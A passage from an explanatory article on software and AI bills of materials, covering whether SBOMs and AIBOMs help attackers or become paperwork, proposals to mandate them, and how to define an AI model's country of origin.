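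Some suppliers worry that an inventory would help attackers. The retailer's inventory, for example, would show which version of the gateway library it runs and where its refund server is. But no published case appears to involve attackers using an SBOM to choose a victim, and the March attack on LiteLLM didn't depend on one. Sharing the inventory only with customers would reduce the risk and keep most of the benefit.

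### Do inventories become paperwork?

Sceptics have good evidence that many SBOMs go unused. Aikido quotes ENISA's conclusion that organisations use them "mainly for compliance purposes", and reports that 20% of respondents did not know whether or how their organisation used them. In Manifest's survey, more than half of the organisations that generated SBOMs did not actively use or manage the data.

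In 2024, ISACA's *Are AI BOMs the Future?* said that few organisations outside regulated industries used SBOMs in their security work, and that practical problems had nearly outweighed the benefits. AppSec Adventures' *SBOMs in 2026* (2026) summarises a more recent debate in which critics called SBOMs messy, inconsistent and hard to use at scale.

AI coding tools may make the lists less complete. Trent explains that a coding agent can copy a vulnerable function from an open-source library and rewrite it slightly. The product then contains the flaw, but the SBOM doesn't list the library because nobody installed it. Friedman replies that companies still need to track the many outside packages that agents install, and that some commercial tools look for copied code.

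Friedman largely accepts that people don't use SBOM data well enough, and blames security vendors for much of this. By Friedman's count, only one of the asset-management tools that companies use to track their systems can import SBOMs. But Friedman also argues that making an SBOM is useful in itself, because a supplier has to find out what is in its product.

In RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), Friedman said companies that once sold only SBOM tools had all changed course because "the point is not to have the SBOM, it's to use the SBOM". Spice Labs, a supply-chain security company that Friedman advises, sponsored the interview. Friedman returned to the subject in a November interview, introduced in Schleifer's *Software Transparency Is Changing* (2026), about why knowing what is inside software is only the beginning.

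Manifest found that 64% of companies receiving reliable data from suppliers reported adopting new technology faster, and about 62% reported fixing security problems faster. This is weak evidence that the data helps, because the companies were judging themselves and those that obtain such data may be better organised in other ways.

AIBOMs are more likely than SBOMs to become unused paperwork. A customer can check an SBOM against large public databases of software flaws. Without an equivalent for model weights, a customer with an excellent list of models could still have few warnings to check it against.

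### Should governments require an AIBOM now?

Friedman and Leiserson want to break a cycle in which customers don't ask for AIBOMs because suppliers don't have them, and suppliers don't make them because customers don't ask. They would start by requiring suppliers to know what is in their AI systems, but not to hand over an AIBOM. Suppliers would have to assess new risks and answer customers' questions about particular components or sources. For example, the retailer could ask the AI company whether its hosted model derives from a compromised one, without seeing the model's full history.

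The payment card industry's security standard offers a precedent. It requires companies to keep an inventory of custom software and its third-party components but doesn't specify the details. Friedman and Leiserson's model contract would extend this to models, datasets, tools and services. It would require a machine-readable SBOM for the software but only suggest an AIBOM for the rest.

A neutral nonprofit would bring together developers, customers, researchers and government agencies to agree on a minimum set of fields. One group would choose the fields, and another would work on contracts and ways to use the data. Under the model law, an official would have 540 days to publish the minimum and another 180 to update the contract rules. If the law took effect at the start of 2027, the second deadline would fall near the end of 2028.

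Friedman and Leiserson admit that the first stage has serious weaknesses. Customers wouldn't see the inventory, so they would have to trust the supplier's statement that it exists and is adequate. Vague rules might give suppliers too little reason to collect the data. Laws against false claims could help, but only if the rules specify which risks suppliers must watch for and how they must respond.

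Friedman has seen this weakness in hardware. A US law bars government contractors from using chips from three Chinese companies and requires them to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains. On the podcast, Friedman said compliance currently amounts to a "pinky swear". Suppliers could answer questions about AI models with similar promises.

The argument for mandating a format now is that voluntary efforts are too slow. Bressers once hoped companies would produce SBOMs because it was the right thing to do, but now thinks they won't without regulation. CycloneDX has had AI fields since 2023, so governments already have a format they could require. In 2021, NTIA had only 60 days to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM, although it could draw on three years of earlier work with industry.

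Friedman and Leiserson reply that an early mandate could lead different customers to demand different AIBOMs. Suppliers would then have to present similar data in several ways, and might oppose the requirement altogether. The long dispute over SPDX's AI fields makes this concern realistic.

A government could avoid most of these obstacles by requiring only a few fields at first. A supplier that holds a model's files can record its name, version, hash and source, and either name the parent model or mark it as unknown. Waiting also risks losing information, because a supplier that doesn't record a model's source when it downloads the files may be unable to find it later.

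### What country does a model come from?

National security rules also create demand for AIBOMs. The US rule on connected vehicles restricts certain hardware and software linked to China or Russia, and Morgan Lewis expects further supply-chain measures aimed at foreign adversaries. A company that uses open-weight models from abroad may need to show where the models came from, even if nobody has found a flaw in them.

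Country of origin sounds like a simple field, but Cursor's Composer 2, which Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, shows how many answers one model can have:

| Possible test | Answer for Composer 2 |
|---|---|
| Where is the company that sells it? | United States |
| Where is the developer of the base model? | China |
| Who did most of the training, measured by computing power? | Cursor, by its own account |
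| Where did the training data come from? | Probably many countries |

A ban on models "from China" could include or exclude Composer 2, depending on how the ban defines origin. The origin of a dataset is no easier to define, because developers often assemble datasets from sources in several countries, as Friedman and Leiserson point out. Even knowing a company's address may not be enough, because a buyer may also care about foreign owners.

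Recording the organisation responsible for each step would be more useful. The retailer's inventory could list the base model's developer, the third party that quantised the model and the retailer itself as the maker of the adapter. Each customer could then apply its own rule, and the retailer wouldn't have to change the inventory whenever a government changed its definition.

A rule about foreign models would still depend on suppliers recording lineage honestly. A supplier could rename a fine-tune of a banned model and leave blank the field that names the parent model. A customer with the weights could compare them with the banned model's, but a customer of a hosted service would have to rely mainly on the supplier's word.
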